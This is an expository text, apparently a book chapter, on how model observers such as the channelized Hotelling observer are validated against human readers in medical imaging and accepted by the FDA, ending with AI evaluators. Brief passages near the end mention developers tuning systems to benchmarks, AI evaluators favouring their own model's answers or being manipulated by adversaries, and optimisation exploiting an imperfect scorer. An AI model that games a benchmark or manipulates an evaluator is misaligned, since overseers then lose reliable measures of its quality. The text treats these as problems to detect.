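MRMC analysis estimates how results vary within a study. In another laboratory, however, readers may work under different conditions and staff may program the same model differently. Ba, Abbey and colleagues measured these differences by sending the same CT images to 13 laboratories in six countries (*Inter-laboratory comparison of Channelized Hotelling Observer computation*, 2018).

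The images came from repeated scans of a tank of water. The organizers, in Lausanne, digitally inserted faint discs 6, 8 and 10 mm wide, with edges modelled on those of real liver lesions. For each size, the laboratories received 200 images with a disc and 200 without, all labelled. They also received 400 unlabelled images at half the radiation dose, some with an 8 mm disc, and had to score each one.

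Every laboratory ran the same CHO, for which the organizers had specified all ten difference-of-Gaussians channels. Each laboratory decided how to divide the images between training and testing and how to estimate uncertainty. Seven also ran the model they believed would best predict human performance, and six tested people.

| Observer | Laboratories | Variation in d′ between laboratories |
|---|---|---|
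| Specified CHO, 6 mm disc | 13 | less than 5% |
| Specified CHO, 8 mm disc | 13 | 16% |
| Specified CHO, 10 mm disc | 13 | 18% |
| Specified CHO, 8 mm disc at half dose | 13 | less than 21% |
| Chosen anthropomorphic model, 8 mm disc at half dose | 7 | more than twofold |
| Readers, 10 mm disc | 6 | 2.5-fold |

**The specified model.** The laboratories agreed fairly well on the CHO's d′, partly because they could correct their work after the organizers circulated the first results. Laboratories that work alone don't have this chance to notice mistakes. Three laboratories revised their results. One had defined the channels in the wrong mathematical domain, another had cropped the images to 64 × 64 pixels, and a third had mistakenly rescaled the pixel values for its anthropomorphic model.

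The task was also easy. The CHO's d′ was above 4 for every disc, so its AUC was practically 1. Ba and colleagues expected more variation with textured backgrounds, unknown positions, smaller signals or fewer images.

The laboratories used the same images and got almost the same d′, but their 95% confidence intervals for d′ differed in length by a factor of ten. One laboratory might therefore call a small difference between two scanners significant while another attributed it to chance.

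Six of the seven laboratories that chose their own anthropomorphic model used some form of CHO, with various channels, and the seventh used machine learning. Several picked a model because it had agreed with people in earlier studies, including some of mammograms and lumpy backgrounds. On the low-dose images, the highest d′ was more than twice the lowest, and every model did significantly better than the people who took the same test.

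The human result came from only three people at the coordinating laboratory, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But these models disagreed with one another, so they could not all have predicted the performance of any one group of readers. Ba and colleagues concluded that a model may predict absolute human performance for only one type of imaging, and that no single anthropomorphic model could yet assess different kinds of scanner.

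Twenty-two readers took forced-choice tests on the normal-dose images. Fifteen were experienced in such tests, seven were new to them, and none was a radiologist. For the 10 mm disc, the laboratories' results ranged from a d′ of 1.7 to 4.2. The range looks smaller in percentages, from 89% to nearly 100% correct. Close to a perfect score, a few answers can change d′ a great deal. Two mistakes in 200 trials give a d′ of 3.3, and with no mistakes d′ has no finite value.

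Display settings probably affected the results. One laboratory adjusted the range of pixel values that the screen spread between black and white, which made the discs stand out more, and it obtained the highest human d′ for all three disc sizes. The other laboratories showed the images unaltered. Most of the monitors were similar, so differences between them did not explain the results.

These differences carry over to any model calibrated with human results. Suppose a model has a d′ of 5 for the largest disc. Its internal noise must be 0.65 times the image noise to match the laboratory whose readers reached 4.2, and 2.8 times the image noise to match the one whose readers reached 1.7. The "human" noise level would therefore differ fourfold between the two laboratories.

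Ba and colleagues called for agreement on how to run reader experiments after seeing how much the human results varied. They also saw the variation as a further reason to use models in place of people. That conclusion needs care, because thirteen laboratories can agree on a d′ that is wrong for human readers. They suggested a more promising test, which is to compare ratios for models and for people, such as how much d′ rises from a 6 mm disc to an 8 mm one.

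The seven-laboratory comparison by Monnin and colleagues, described earlier, shows how much the agreement on the CHO depended on its detailed specification. The laboratories were free to choose how to measure sharpness and noise, so their d′ values differed even without an eye filter. Their estimates of the peak noise power differed by up to 40% with standard image settings and 70% with sharper ones, mainly because they measured the noise in different parts of the image. Two laboratories that used the same program got different sharpness curves because one had switched on an optional correction.

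### Training images and test images

Some of the disagreement between laboratories comes from how they used their images. An observer such as the CHO learns its template from a sample of images, so the template partly reflects random noise in that sample. Testing the observer on the same images makes its d′ too high, because the template is fitted to their noise. On new images that fit to noise hurts performance, so d′ is lower than it would be with unlimited training.

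A simple case shows the size of both errors. Suppose a CHO has ten channels, is given the covariance of their outputs, and would have a d′ of 1 with unlimited training images. It estimates only the mean signal, using *N* images of each kind. Its d′ is then about √(1 + 20/*N*) on the training images and 1/√(1 + 18/*N*) on new ones.

| Training images of each kind | d′ on the same images | d′ on new images |
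|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

An investigator can therefore mistake poor training for human-like performance. If readers have a d′ of 0.86, the observer trained on 50 images of each kind matches them on new images without internal noise, but it no longer matches them when trained on more images. Testing the observer on its training images instead raises its measured performance, so the results of Ott and colleagues, who did this, are hard to interpret.

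In the 13-laboratory exercise, eight laboratories trained and tested on the same 200 images of each kind, though two of them corrected for the resulting bias. Most of the others kept separate images for testing, typically 100 of each kind. Using separate test images made little difference to d′. Two participants, Frank Samuelson and Rongping Zeng of the FDA, calculated d′ both ways for the 10 mm disc with different numbers of training images, and the two results converged at about 200. Ba and colleagues note that the results would have differed significantly with only 50.

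The figure of 200 images applies to this exercise and is not a general rule. The discs were easy for the CHO to detect, and template errors matter less when the signal is strong. In the simple case above, with a d′ of 1, the two results still differ by about 9% at 200 images.

Investigators can also correct for the bias by plotting d′ against 1/*N*. The points fall close to a straight line, and extending it to 1/*N* = 0 estimates d′ with unlimited training. Another method, by Adam Wunderlich and colleagues, uses all the images for both training and testing, corrects the bias mathematically and calculates an exact 95% confidence interval. *Assessment of task-based image quality for abdominal CT protocols* used it to compare 12 CT scanners. Two laboratories in the exercise used this method, and their intervals agreed.

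Most of the other laboratories used the *bootstrap*. A program draws a new set of images at random from the original set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates d′. It repeats this many times and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. Two laboratories redrew only the test images, one redrew only the training images, and six redrew both. Redrawing only the test images measures the uncertainty for one observer with a fixed template, and leaves out how much d′ would change if that observer had been trained on other images. Wunderlich's interval applies to an observer with unlimited training. The laboratories were therefore partly measuring different things, and Ba and colleagues found no consensus on which source of variation to report.

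MRMC analysis can account for the choice of training images. In *Integration of spatio-temporal contrast sensitivity with a multi-slice channelized Hotelling observer* (2013), the researchers divided 6,000 breast scans into separate groups and trained five copies of a CHO, each on a different group. They then tested all five copies on the same remaining scans and analysed them as if they were five readers. The "reader" variance in such a study measures only how much the model depends on its training images, not how much radiologists would differ.

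## When does a validated observer stop predicting people?

A study with enough readers and cases can show that a model observer would also match new readers on new images of the same kind, but not that it would match them on other kinds of image. Investigators often validate an observer on simple images, such as scans of a water tank with a faint disc in a known place. They may then apply it to images of patients, to tasks that involve searching, or to software that didn't exist when they tested it. They may also use it to choose the settings of a scanner or program, which makes its errors matter more. Experiments have tested all of these steps, with mixed results.

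### From uniform backgrounds to anatomy

Han, Kim and Baek (2018) compared several model observers with people in breast CT in *Human and model observer performance for lesion detection*. They simulated breasts that were half glandular tissue and half fat, with a 2 mm sphere as the lesion. They reconstructed the images with three filters, which suppress fine detail to different degrees, and two methods of interpolation. Seven people took forced-choice tests with four images at a time, where guessing would give 25% correct. Their average accuracy ranged from 72% to 93% across the six combinations of filter and interpolation and two viewing planes.

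The researchers fitted four anthropomorphic observers to these results, adjusting one quantity in each. They adjusted the internal noise of two CHOs and of a nonprewhitening observer whose eye filter peaked at 4 cycles per degree. The fourth observer had no internal noise, and they adjusted the peak of its eye filter instead. It fitted best in both planes, with the peak at about 1 cycle per millimetre.

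On a uniform background, the same observer still fitted well, but only when its eye filter peaked at about 1.5 cycles per millimetre. The filter is supposed to describe human vision, which doesn't change with the background, so moving its peak must partly compensate for something the model leaves out. The CHOs agreed well with people on the uniform background in one of the two planes, but less well in breast tissue. A laboratory that had validated a CHO only on the uniform background would have missed this. Han and colleagues fitted and compared the models on the same conditions, so even the best observer was calibrated but not tested on new conditions. They also warn that an eye filter tuned to one lesion size may not suit another.

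The power of breast texture falls with spatial frequency *f* roughly as 1/*f*^β, and earlier mammography work had linked a smaller β to easier detection. The study found the opposite in one plane of its CT images. There, β was 2.23 in the condition where people were most accurate and 1.89 where they were least accurate. A filter that suppresses fine noise makes lesions easier to see but also steepens the spectrum, which raises β. The earlier rule came from images in which anatomy was the main obstacle to detection, whereas noise mattered more in these CT images.

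Two backgrounds that both look realistic can also favour different scanner settings. Kavuri and Das (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials*, simulated tomosynthesis, which builds slices of the breast from X-ray views taken along an arc. The total dose was fixed, so using more views meant a lower dose for each. Three non-radiologists searched the slices for a 3 mm lesion. Their accuracy stopped improving at about 11 views in breast models derived from patients' CT scans, but improved up to 25 in mathematically generated breasts, which contain more fine structure.

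With three readers and 72 test images per condition, the exact turning points are uncertain. But the results came from human readers, so even a model observer that matched people perfectly on one set of breasts could lead to the wrong number of views for the other.

### From a known location to a search

Most validation experiments specify where any lesion would be, but a radiologist usually has to look for it. People see fine detail only with the fovea, the small central area of the retina, so they must move their eyes to search. A standard model observer can search by applying its template to every location and taking the highest score, but it processes every location at the same resolution.

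In *Medical Image Quality Metrics for Foveated Model Observers*, Lago, Abbey and Eckstein (2021) tracked the eyes of seven students as they searched simulated noise for a signal. The signal was either a tiny sharp-edged sphere, like a microcalcification (a speck of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer), or a larger, blurred blob, like a mass. The students searched either a single slice or a scrollable stack of 100 slices.

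On average, they spent 3.2 seconds on a single slice and 22.6 seconds on a stack of 100 slices. At the typical fixation length, that is about 13 fixations for the single slice and only about 45 for the whole stack. They looked directly at the small signal in 40% of single-slice trials and 15% of stack trials.

In *A foveated channelized Hotelling search model predicts dissociations in human performance*, Lago, Abbey and Eckstein report that people detected the small signal significantly better than the large one in single slices. In stacks, people detected the small signal no better than the large one, or worse. Neither a standard channelized Hotelling observer (CHO) nor a nonprewhitening observer with an eye filter showed a similar pattern.

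A simple calculation shows how such a reversal can arise. Suppose the small signal has a d′ of 4 when a reader looks straight at it and 0.5 otherwise, while the large signal has a d′ of 1.6 when fixated and 1.3 otherwise. If readers fixate both signals at the rates above, the average d′ is:

| Task | Small signal | Large signal |
|---|---|---|
| Known location | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Search of one slice (40% fixated) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
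| Search of a stack (15% fixated) | 1.0 | 1.3 |

An engineer who tested signals only at known locations would conclude that the small signal was easy to see and didn't need protecting. But in the stack, readers would miss it more often than the large one.

**Foveated observers.** To predict this effect, Lago, Abbey and Eckstein (2020), in *Foveated Model Observers for Visual Search in 3D Medical Images*, proposed an observer whose vision becomes coarser away from its point of gaze. In the CHO version, the frequency of every channel at a distance of *E* degrees from the point of gaze is divided by

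$$1+0.71\,E^{1.70}$$

The finest channel responds best to 16 cycles per degree at the point of gaze, 9.4 at 1 degree away, 2.9 at 3 degrees and 1.0 at 6 degrees. A tiny sharp signal consists largely of fine detail, so it fades quickly with distance from the point of gaze, while a blurred mass remains visible further out. At every fixation, the model calculates a likelihood ratio for each location. It then multiplies each location's ratios across fixations and bases its decision on the highest product.

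The researchers calibrated the model in a separate experiment where people judged signals at known distances from where they were looking. They then tested it on searches, where it agreed closely with people for both signals. This is validation in the strict sense because the model had to predict performance on a new task, although the signals were the same. But the model followed the eye movements and scrolling that the researchers had recorded from each person on each trial, so using it this way on a new type of image would require another human study.

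The 2021 paper therefore tests a shortcut that averages d′ over distances from the point of gaze:

$$\langle d'\rangle=\sum_E p(E)\,d'_E$$

Here *d*′_E is detectability at distance *E*, and *p*(*E*) is the probability that the closest fixation in a trial falls at that distance from the signal. Probabilities measured with an eye tracker gave the best results, followed by probabilities estimated from search time and image size. Both versions ordered the two signals correctly in slices and in stacks, but two simpler averages that ignored how people search each got the order wrong in either slices or stacks. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut is less accurate than the full model, and suggest using it to identify imaging systems that need further investigation.

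The full model has also predicted the effect of a change in how readers view the images. In Klein, Lago and colleagues' *A 2D synthesized image improves the 3D search for foveated visual systems*, people searched a stack with or without a flat image synthesized from it. The flat image guided them to suspicious regions and reduced their search errors. The model, following human eye movements, reproduced the improvement. Most of this evidence comes from simulated images, though Evans, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *A foveated channelized Hotelling observer model extended to anatomical liver CT images*, have begun to apply the approach to CT.

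Searching a volume doesn't always put small signals at a disadvantage. *Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* found that people located small targets more efficiently in volumes than in single images, relative to the best performance the images allowed. Its images covered much less of the visual field than Lago and colleagues' images, which could span 30 degrees, so peripheral vision played a smaller part.

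Peripheral vision can also guide readers well. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* describes a study in which radiologists covered only 26% of the lung tissue with central vision but fixated about 75% of the nodules. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites another study that measured 69% coverage, possibly because it defined central vision differently. How misleading a known-location test is therefore depends on the size of the search area and how visible the lesion is in peripheral vision.

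Another kind of observer imitates search without using recorded eye movements. It first picks a few suspicious places, then examines them more closely. In *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, Lin and Gifford (2026) compared such observers with four people who were looking for lesions in lumpy backgrounds. A version that used the same image features in both stages predicted human performance poorly. Using different features in each stage improved the predictions, especially for images from very small or very large pinholes. One version matched people well at the three smallest pinhole sizes but not across the whole range.

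### From conventional to learned processing

Many validated observers were tested on images from conventional software. Neural networks can change the noise and signal in ways that affect observers differently.

In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, Kaiyan Li, Weimin Zhou, Hua Li and Mark Anastasio trained networks to remove noise from simulated nuclear-medicine images. The signal was a small blurred spot at a known place in a lumpy background. They varied the networks' depth from 3 to 13 layers and compared several observers on 20,000 test images. The error and similarity figures below are for one of their two nonlinear designs.

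| Measure | Effect of going from 3 to 13 layers |
|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | Improved from 13.1 to 11.5 |
| SSIM | Improved from 0.937 to 0.954 |
| Approximate ideal observer | AUC fell |
| Hotelling observer | AUC fell |
| CHO with internal noise | Little change |
| Nonprewhitening observer | Little change |

All four observers did better on the original noisy images than on the denoised ones. The data processing inequality implies that denoising could not have helped the ideal observer, but it could have helped the others. A shallow neural-network observer did detect more signals after a three-layer network had removed the noise, but the benefit disappeared when either the observer or the denoising network was deeper.

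The losses came from changes in how pixels vary together. Denoising removed almost all variation in some combinations of pixels, which disrupted the information the Hotelling observer uses. The nonprewhitening template ignores these correlations, and the CHO accounts for them only through its ten channels.

Tests on a simpler, linear network showed where the information was lost. A version of the Hotelling observer had an AUC of 0.638 on the noisy images, and its AUC stayed the same through the intermediate layers of a 15-layer network. It fell to 0.616 only at the last layer, which merges 32 sets of features into a single image. In the nonlinear network, the loss was greatest for small signals, because they contribute little to the average pixel error that training minimized.

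The best network therefore depends on the observer. An investigator using a Hotelling observer would choose a shallow network, while one using a CHO would see little difference between networks. The study had no human readers, so it can't show which observer predicts people on these images. The CHO was designed to imitate human readers, but its internal noise setting came from an earlier study of images with ramp-spectrum noise. Nobody had checked that the setting still matched human readers after a network had changed the noise. When the FDA tested readers on MRI images processed by a neural network, its observer failed to predict most of their improvement at the lower amount of scan data.

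The same observer can give different results depending on how it is calculated. In *Nonprewhitening model observers in the Fourier and spatial domain*, Poludniowski, Titternes and colleagues tested the nonprewhitening observer on detecting a 2 mm spot of dilute iodine in scans of a plastic abdomen. The spatial-frequency shortcut, already unreliable for strong iterative reconstruction, also gave different results from the pixel calculation for deep-learning reconstruction.

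| Reconstruction | AUC, frequency shortcut | AUC, from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, 0% strength (close to conventional) | 0.833 | 0.838 |
| Iterative, 100% strength | 0.853 | 0.818 |
| Deep learning, low strength | 0.868 | 0.847 |
| Deep learning, high strength | 0.893 | 0.851 |

If d′² is proportional to dose, the shortcut implies that a hospital could switch from the top row to the bottom one and cut the dose by about 40% without losing detectability. The pixel calculation implies a cut of about 10%.

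The pixel calculation is the more accurate version of this observer, but that does not show that it matches people. The study's human results came from five readers who judged images from a different scanner, made with two strengths of iterative reconstruction. No readers judged the deep-learning images. Poludniowski and colleagues also chose the observer's internal noise to match those readers, so the agreement in overall level results from calibration.

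In an earlier study, the same group had fitted the shortcut to the same readers reasonably well by using more internal noise. The fit worked because the human data covered only a narrow range of processing. With that much noise, the shortcut would no longer agree with the pixel calculation on conventional images, where the two should be nearly identical. Readers' results on unprocessed images would have been a stricter test, but the group didn't have any such results.

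### Choosing settings by the model's score

An investigator who compares two settings needs the observer to be right only about those two. Searching many settings for the highest score demands more of the observer, because the search tends to pick settings that the observer overrates.

Suppose there are 100 possible settings, and human accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The observer's errors are independent of human accuracy and also have a standard deviation of 3 points. If both follow a normal distribution, the setting with the highest model score will on average appear 10.6 points better than a typical setting. For people it will be only 5.3 points better, although the best setting for them would have gained 7.5. Optimization still helps people here, but only half as much as the model's score suggests. (The same problem arises when developers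 train AI systems against an AI evaluator.)

The clearest tests in imaging involve JPEG 2000, a standard for compressing images. Its options affect which details survive, and the recommended settings came from fidelity measures on non-medical images. In *Automated optimization of JPEG 2000 encoder options based on model observer performance*, Zhang, Pham and Eckstein (2004) looked for better settings with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. They scored each candidate by how well a nonprewhitening observer with an eye filter detected simulated defects in real X-ray images of the heart's arteries.

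The researchers then tested people, who performed about 75% better with the tuned settings than with the default ones at high compression, such as when a file was reduced to a thirtieth of its size. Three other model observers also improved, so the gains were not specific to the observer used for tuning. *Optimization of model observer performance for signal known exactly but variable tasks* (Eckstein, Zhang and colleagues, 2003) reported human gains of 18–24% in an earlier experiment.

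These results show that tuning to a model observer can help people a great deal, but not that the chosen settings were the best for people. The default settings were also a weak baseline, because their designers had not optimized them for finding defects in arteries.

**Training a network.** A neural network offers far more ways to raise a model's score than a few compression options. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPASHT*, trained one to improve heart scans made from fewer views than usual. For a full-view image *f* and the network's version *f̂*, the quantity that training minimized was essentially

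$$L=\lVert f-\hat f\rVert^2+\lVert U(f-\hat f)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary pixel error. In the second, *U* contains the channels of a CHO, centred on where a defect was or could have been. The network was therefore trained to preserve the information the CHO uses there, but not to raise the CHO's detection score directly.

Four trained readers, none of them a physician, then rated 60 cases made from a third of the usual views. Their mean AUC was 0.55 without the network, 0.68 with it and 0.78 with a full scan. All four improved with the network, which recovered a little over half of the mean AUC lost by using fewer views. But the readers knew the two places where a defect could be, and the defects were synthetic.

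The readers did not see images from a network trained on pixel error alone. Only a CHO was used to compare that network with the one trained with the CHO term, and its results generally favoured the latter. This was predictable, because training had taught that network to preserve the outputs of channels like the CHO's. The human results show that the complete method helped people, but not how much of the improvement came from including a model observer in training.

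### How far a validation extends

Evidence that an observer matches people covers only the task, the kind of image and the processing that investigators tested. Extending it further is a prediction. One such extension, from an easier task to a more realistic one, succeeded in the compression experiments. The defect varied in size and shape from image to image in both tasks, but only in the easier one did the observer know beforehand which defect to look for. In *Effect of image compression for model and human observers in signal-known-statistically tasks*, Eckstein, Pham and Abbey (2002) found that either task would lead to the same choice between JPEG 2000 and the older JPEG standard.

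Zhang, Pham and Eckstein (2004) found in *Evaluation of JPEG 2000 encoder options* that the options affected people and four model observers in similar ways, and that results on the easier task reliably predicted those on the harder one. The 75% gain appeared in both tasks, although the program had tuned the settings only on the easier one.

This success does not extend to searching a whole organ, because the defect could appear in only one of four simulated arteries. Uncertainty about a defect's shape affects both people and model observers, but a search through 100 slices is also limited by human peripheral vision, which a standard model observer does not simulate. Extending a validated observer is riskier when the new task exposes a human weakness that the model lacks, or when new processing changes image properties that people and the model use differently. In such cases, investigators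 need new reader tests that include the conditions where people and the model are most likely to disagree, such as small lesions in heavily processed images.

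## When do regulators accept a model observer instead of readers?

Testing a new scanner with human readers is slow, and in breast imaging it can expose women to extra radiation. The FDA accepts model observers as part of the evidence for some claims about CT scanners. Its scientists have also tested whether a fully simulated trial, with model observers as the readers, would have led to the same decision as a real one.

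### A simulated trial of breast tomosynthesis

The real trial supported Siemens's application for FDA approval of tomosynthesis on one of its machines as a replacement for mammography. It took about four years. Seven clinics imaged women with both methods, and 31 radiologists took part. The analysis covered 326 women.

Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, repeated the trial by computer and called their version VICTRE (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation). One program generated 3,000 breasts with random arrangements of fat, glands, ducts and blood vessels. They discarded 14 because of computing errors, which left 2,986 virtual patients. A second program compressed each breast, and a third traced X-rays through it to produce images like those from the Siemens machine.

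The researchers inserted lesions in about two-thirds of the patients. Every lesion was either the same 5 mm mass with spiky edges or the same cluster of five calcium specks. They cut out small regions with and without lesions, about 31,000 for mammography and 28,000 for tomosynthesis. The readers were 30 copies of a channelized Hotelling observer (CHO) with five Laguerre-Gauss channels, each trained on a different set of images. Each copy was given the possible location of a lesion and only had to detect whether one was there.

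| | Human trial | VICTRE |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, mammography | 0.818 | 0.901 |
| AUC, tomosynthesis | 0.861 | 0.960 |
| Gain, all lesions (standard error) | 0.043 (0.017) | 0.059 (0.006) |
| Gain, masses | 0.065 (0.017) | 0.090 (0.008) |
| Gain, calcifications | −0.047 (0.032) | 0.027 (0.004) |

Both trials favoured tomosynthesis overall. Badano and colleagues concluded that simulated data would have led to a similar regulatory assessment of these two devices. VICTRE took 1.75 years and, by their estimate, used about a third as many resources as the human trial.

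Before the trial, the researchers adjusted the lesions until mammography performed about as well as in published studies, so the mammography AUC is partly a result of calibration. The overall gain was still a prediction, because they did not analyse tomosynthesis performance during this stage and fixed all their models before the pilot study.

The agreement between VICTRE and the human trial is less precise than it looks. Their overall gains differ by 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.020 to 0.051, so VICTRE would have passed an equivalence test only with a margin above 0.051, which is more than the entire gain in the human trial. The difference in lesion mix also brought the two gains closer together. VICTRE had almost equal numbers of masses and calcifications, while the human trial had 85 masses and 29 calcified lesions. With the human trial's mix, VICTRE's gain would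 have been about 0.074 instead of 0.059. Chance could still explain the larger gap, mainly because the human result is so uncertain.

VICTRE did not match the radiologists' absolute performance, so a hospital could not have used it to predict how many cancers its radiologists would miss. If responses are normally distributed, the AUCs also imply that tomosynthesis raised d′ more in VICTRE (by about 0.65) than in the human trial (by about 0.25).

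The two trials' estimates for calcifications had opposite signs. Badano and colleagues called the results consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcifications in both trials. The estimate from the human trial is uncertain, and the true effect may be zero. But the two estimates differ by 0.074, about 2.3 standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce.

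Badano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Virtual patients don't move, so tiny specks may look sharper than in real scans. The human trial also classified any lesion with a calcified finding as a calcification, and it used two views of each breast while VICTRE used one.

Another possible reason is that the CHO was given the signal's location and did not have to search for it, which Badano and colleagues list as a limitation. Radiologists scroll through a tomosynthesis stack, and Lago and colleagues found that people often overlook small signals in these stacks. Using an observer that doesn't search may therefore overrate tomosynthesis for calcifications.

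A single success is also weak evidence, because a simulation that always favoured tomosynthesis would have passed the same test. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes a more demanding case. A simulation with more than 11,000 virtual hearts compared two implantable defibrillators and reproduced the result of a human trial that had contradicted its investigators' hypothesis.

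Pathmanathan and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, warn that a simulated trial may reach the right answer for the wrong reason, so they recommend validating its parts as well as its final result. One part is the model of the clinician, which in VICTRE is the CHO. They knew of no simulated trial in which anyone had validated the clinician model separately on independent data.

Badano and colleagues cited earlier evidence that this kind of CHO follows human trends, but only for roughly round targets in backgrounds without strong directional texture. Soares, Borges and colleagues later had to recalibrate VICTRE's observer for real mammograms with inserted calcifications. In *Predicting the quality of digital mammography* (2025), they added internal noise until its average AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, similar to the results of their earlier studies with people.

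### Evidence in proportion to risk

A simulation may be good enough for choosing between prototypes but not for replacing a clinical trial. The FDA applies this principle in its guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance builds on a 2018 engineering standard, and its recommendations are not binding. Pathmanathan (2024), in a presentation of the same title, explained its nine steps, which come down to four main tasks:

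1. **State the question.** It should be specific and concern the real world, not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A better question is whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load.
2. **Define the context of use.** The manufacturer describes what the model will contribute to the answer, and whether laboratory, animal or clinical evidence will contribute too.
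3. **Assess the model risk.** This is the possibility that the model's results will lead to a wrong decision that harms someone. It depends on the model's *influence*, meaning how much the decision relies on it, and on the *consequence* of a wrong decision, which may range from inconvenience to death.
4. **Match the evidence to the risk.** For a laboratory test of the model, the manufacturer might use one sample, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion. A higher risk calls for a more rigorous choice.

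The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain why their planned evidence will be sufficient, and ask the agency for feedback, before they collect that evidence. After collecting it, manufacturers assess whether the results support the intended use.

Suppose a company simulates a new tomosynthesis scanner with a CHO as the reader. If it uses the results only to choose the number of X-ray views, and a human trial will follow, the model has little influence on whether the scanner reaches patients. If the simulation is the only evidence that the scanner can replace mammography, it has a lot of influence, and a wrong answer could mean missed cancers. One earlier success like VICTRE's might justify using the simulation to choose the number of views, but it would be weak evidence for skipping a human trial.

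The FDA decides case by case how much evidence a submission needs. It does not set a correlation or equivalence margin that makes a model acceptable.

The guidance applies only to models based on physics or other known mechanisms, and excludes statistical models, machine learning and AI. It clearly covers VICTRE's simulation of X-rays. The CHO is a less obvious case because it learns its template from sample images. The guidance excludes neural-network observers, such as the one FDA scientists built for MRI.

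In April 2026 the FDA still listed the 2023 text as final. The FDA's separate guidance on AI models used in the life cycle of drugs begins with the same three steps: defining the question, defining the context of use and assessing the model's risk.

### Claims about CT scanners

Manufacturers already use model observers to support claims about CT software. In one FDA clearance, summarized by the consultancy Innolitics, the manufacturer used a model observer and standard test objects to show that faint targets were as detectable with its deep-learning reconstruction method as with its older software. The submission also included other laboratory tests and clinical testing.

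The FDA does not require a particular observer or set of channels for such claims, according to *CT metal artifact reduction algorithms* (Vaishnav, Ghammraoui and colleagues, 2020), a paper by scientists from the agency and the scanner maker Canon. They write that the choice should be "motivated by human performance", and that the FDA considers human readers' ratings of image quality unlikely to be enough for specific claims, especially quantitative ones.

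Their own example is software that removes the streaks metal implants cause in CT images. They simulated a head with metal fillings and implants and tested two simple correction programs. A CHO with ten difference-of-Gaussians channels had to detect a faint disc at the centre of the head. At one fixed dose, both programs improved detection at every signal strength. When they varied the dose, one program raised the AUC by up to about 0.2, but the other made detection worse than no correction over part of the range.

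The wording of a claim should reflect these limits. Vaishnav and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could claim better detection for the second program "in a simulation study" with a head phantom, over the tested range of doses and signal strengths. They regard simulation as partial support and would expect the manufacturer to check the results against scans of a physical test object. They also note that researchers have done little to validate CHO channels on images with strong streaks.

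The FDA also offers manufacturers its own CHO program, LCD-CT. According to the agency's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, the program measures how well an observer detects faint targets at known locations in images from newer reconstruction and denoising methods, including deep learning. The main version uses Laguerre-Gauss channels, but users can choose difference-of-Gaussians or Gabor channels instead. The FDA warns in the *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* that it has not evaluated whether its tools suit any specific context of use, so a manufacturer that uses LCD-CT still has to justify that choice.

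The advocacy group PEER, acting for itself and an FDA scientist, challenged the program in an *Information Quality Act Demand for Correction* (2025). It called the CHO "unfalsifiable and unreliable" and asked the FDA to remove LCD-CT from the catalog. The FDA answered in its *Response to IQA 84 Demand* (2026), and PEER then filed an *Information Quality Act Request for Reconsideration* (2026).

Critics can fairly call a CHO unfalsifiable if investigators reset its internal noise for every new group of readers. If the settings are fixed, its predictions can fail, as one did in the Mayo Clinic's 2013 experiment. A CHO's reliability depends on the images and on what the investigator wants to predict.

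### FDA scientists on AI evaluators

Aldo Badano, who led VICTRE, has since co-written *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), which compares three ways to test medical systems that generate text or images: standard benchmarks, human experts and AI evaluators. The paper is research from an FDA laboratory, not agency policy, so manufacturers don't have to follow it.

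Each method has drawbacks. Developers can tune a system to a benchmark without making it better in practice. In one study that Garcia and colleagues cite, small changes to a programming benchmark lowered the scores of 51 models by an average of 39.4%. Human experts can recognize clinical risks that a benchmark misses, but they cost too much for large-scale use. AI evaluators could monitor a product continuously after its release. But besides the biases already mentioned, they may favour answers written by the same model they use, and an adversary may be able to manipulate them.

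Garcia and colleagues therefore set a high standard for using an AI evaluator to monitor products on the market. Its developers must first show that it adequately replicates human assessment. It must then be rechecked periodically, because its performance may drift and its errors carry over into the assessment of whatever it evaluates.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI evaluator to check radiology reports written by another AI system. The hospital monitors the share of reports the evaluator flags.

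| | Faulty reports | Share of faulty reports flagged | Share of sound reports flagged | All reports flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 90% | 3% | 4.7% |
| Evaluator becomes too strict | 2% | 90% | 6% | 7.7% |
| Reports get worse, evaluator misses more | 4% | 50% | 3% | 4.9% |

In the second row, the reports seem to have become much worse, although only the evaluator has changed. In the third, the true error rate has doubled, but the hospital sees almost no change. The hospital could detect either problem by having radiologists check random samples of flagged and unflagged reports.

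For safety-critical uses, Garcia and colleagues (2025) conclude from current evidence that AI evaluators could complement human evaluation rather than replace it. Badano and colleagues took a similar view of simulated trials in 2018. Garcia and colleagues do not specify how closely an evaluator must agree with human experts, how many experts a validation needs, or how often to repeat it.

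## How are AI evaluators checked against human raters?

Developers who replace human raters with an AI evaluator usually have people label a sample of the same outputs and report how often the two agree. There is no accepted threshold for agreement, and an evaluator can agree with people often while missing most of the cases it should find. Since 2025, researchers have proposed statistical tests for deciding whether an evaluator can take a rater's place. A few have also measured how replacing raters changes a study's conclusions.

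### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which the rater and the evaluator give the same label. It can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose a rater and an evaluator check the same 200 transcripts for deception, and each flags 10 of them:

| | Evaluator flags | Evaluator does not flag |
|---|---|---|
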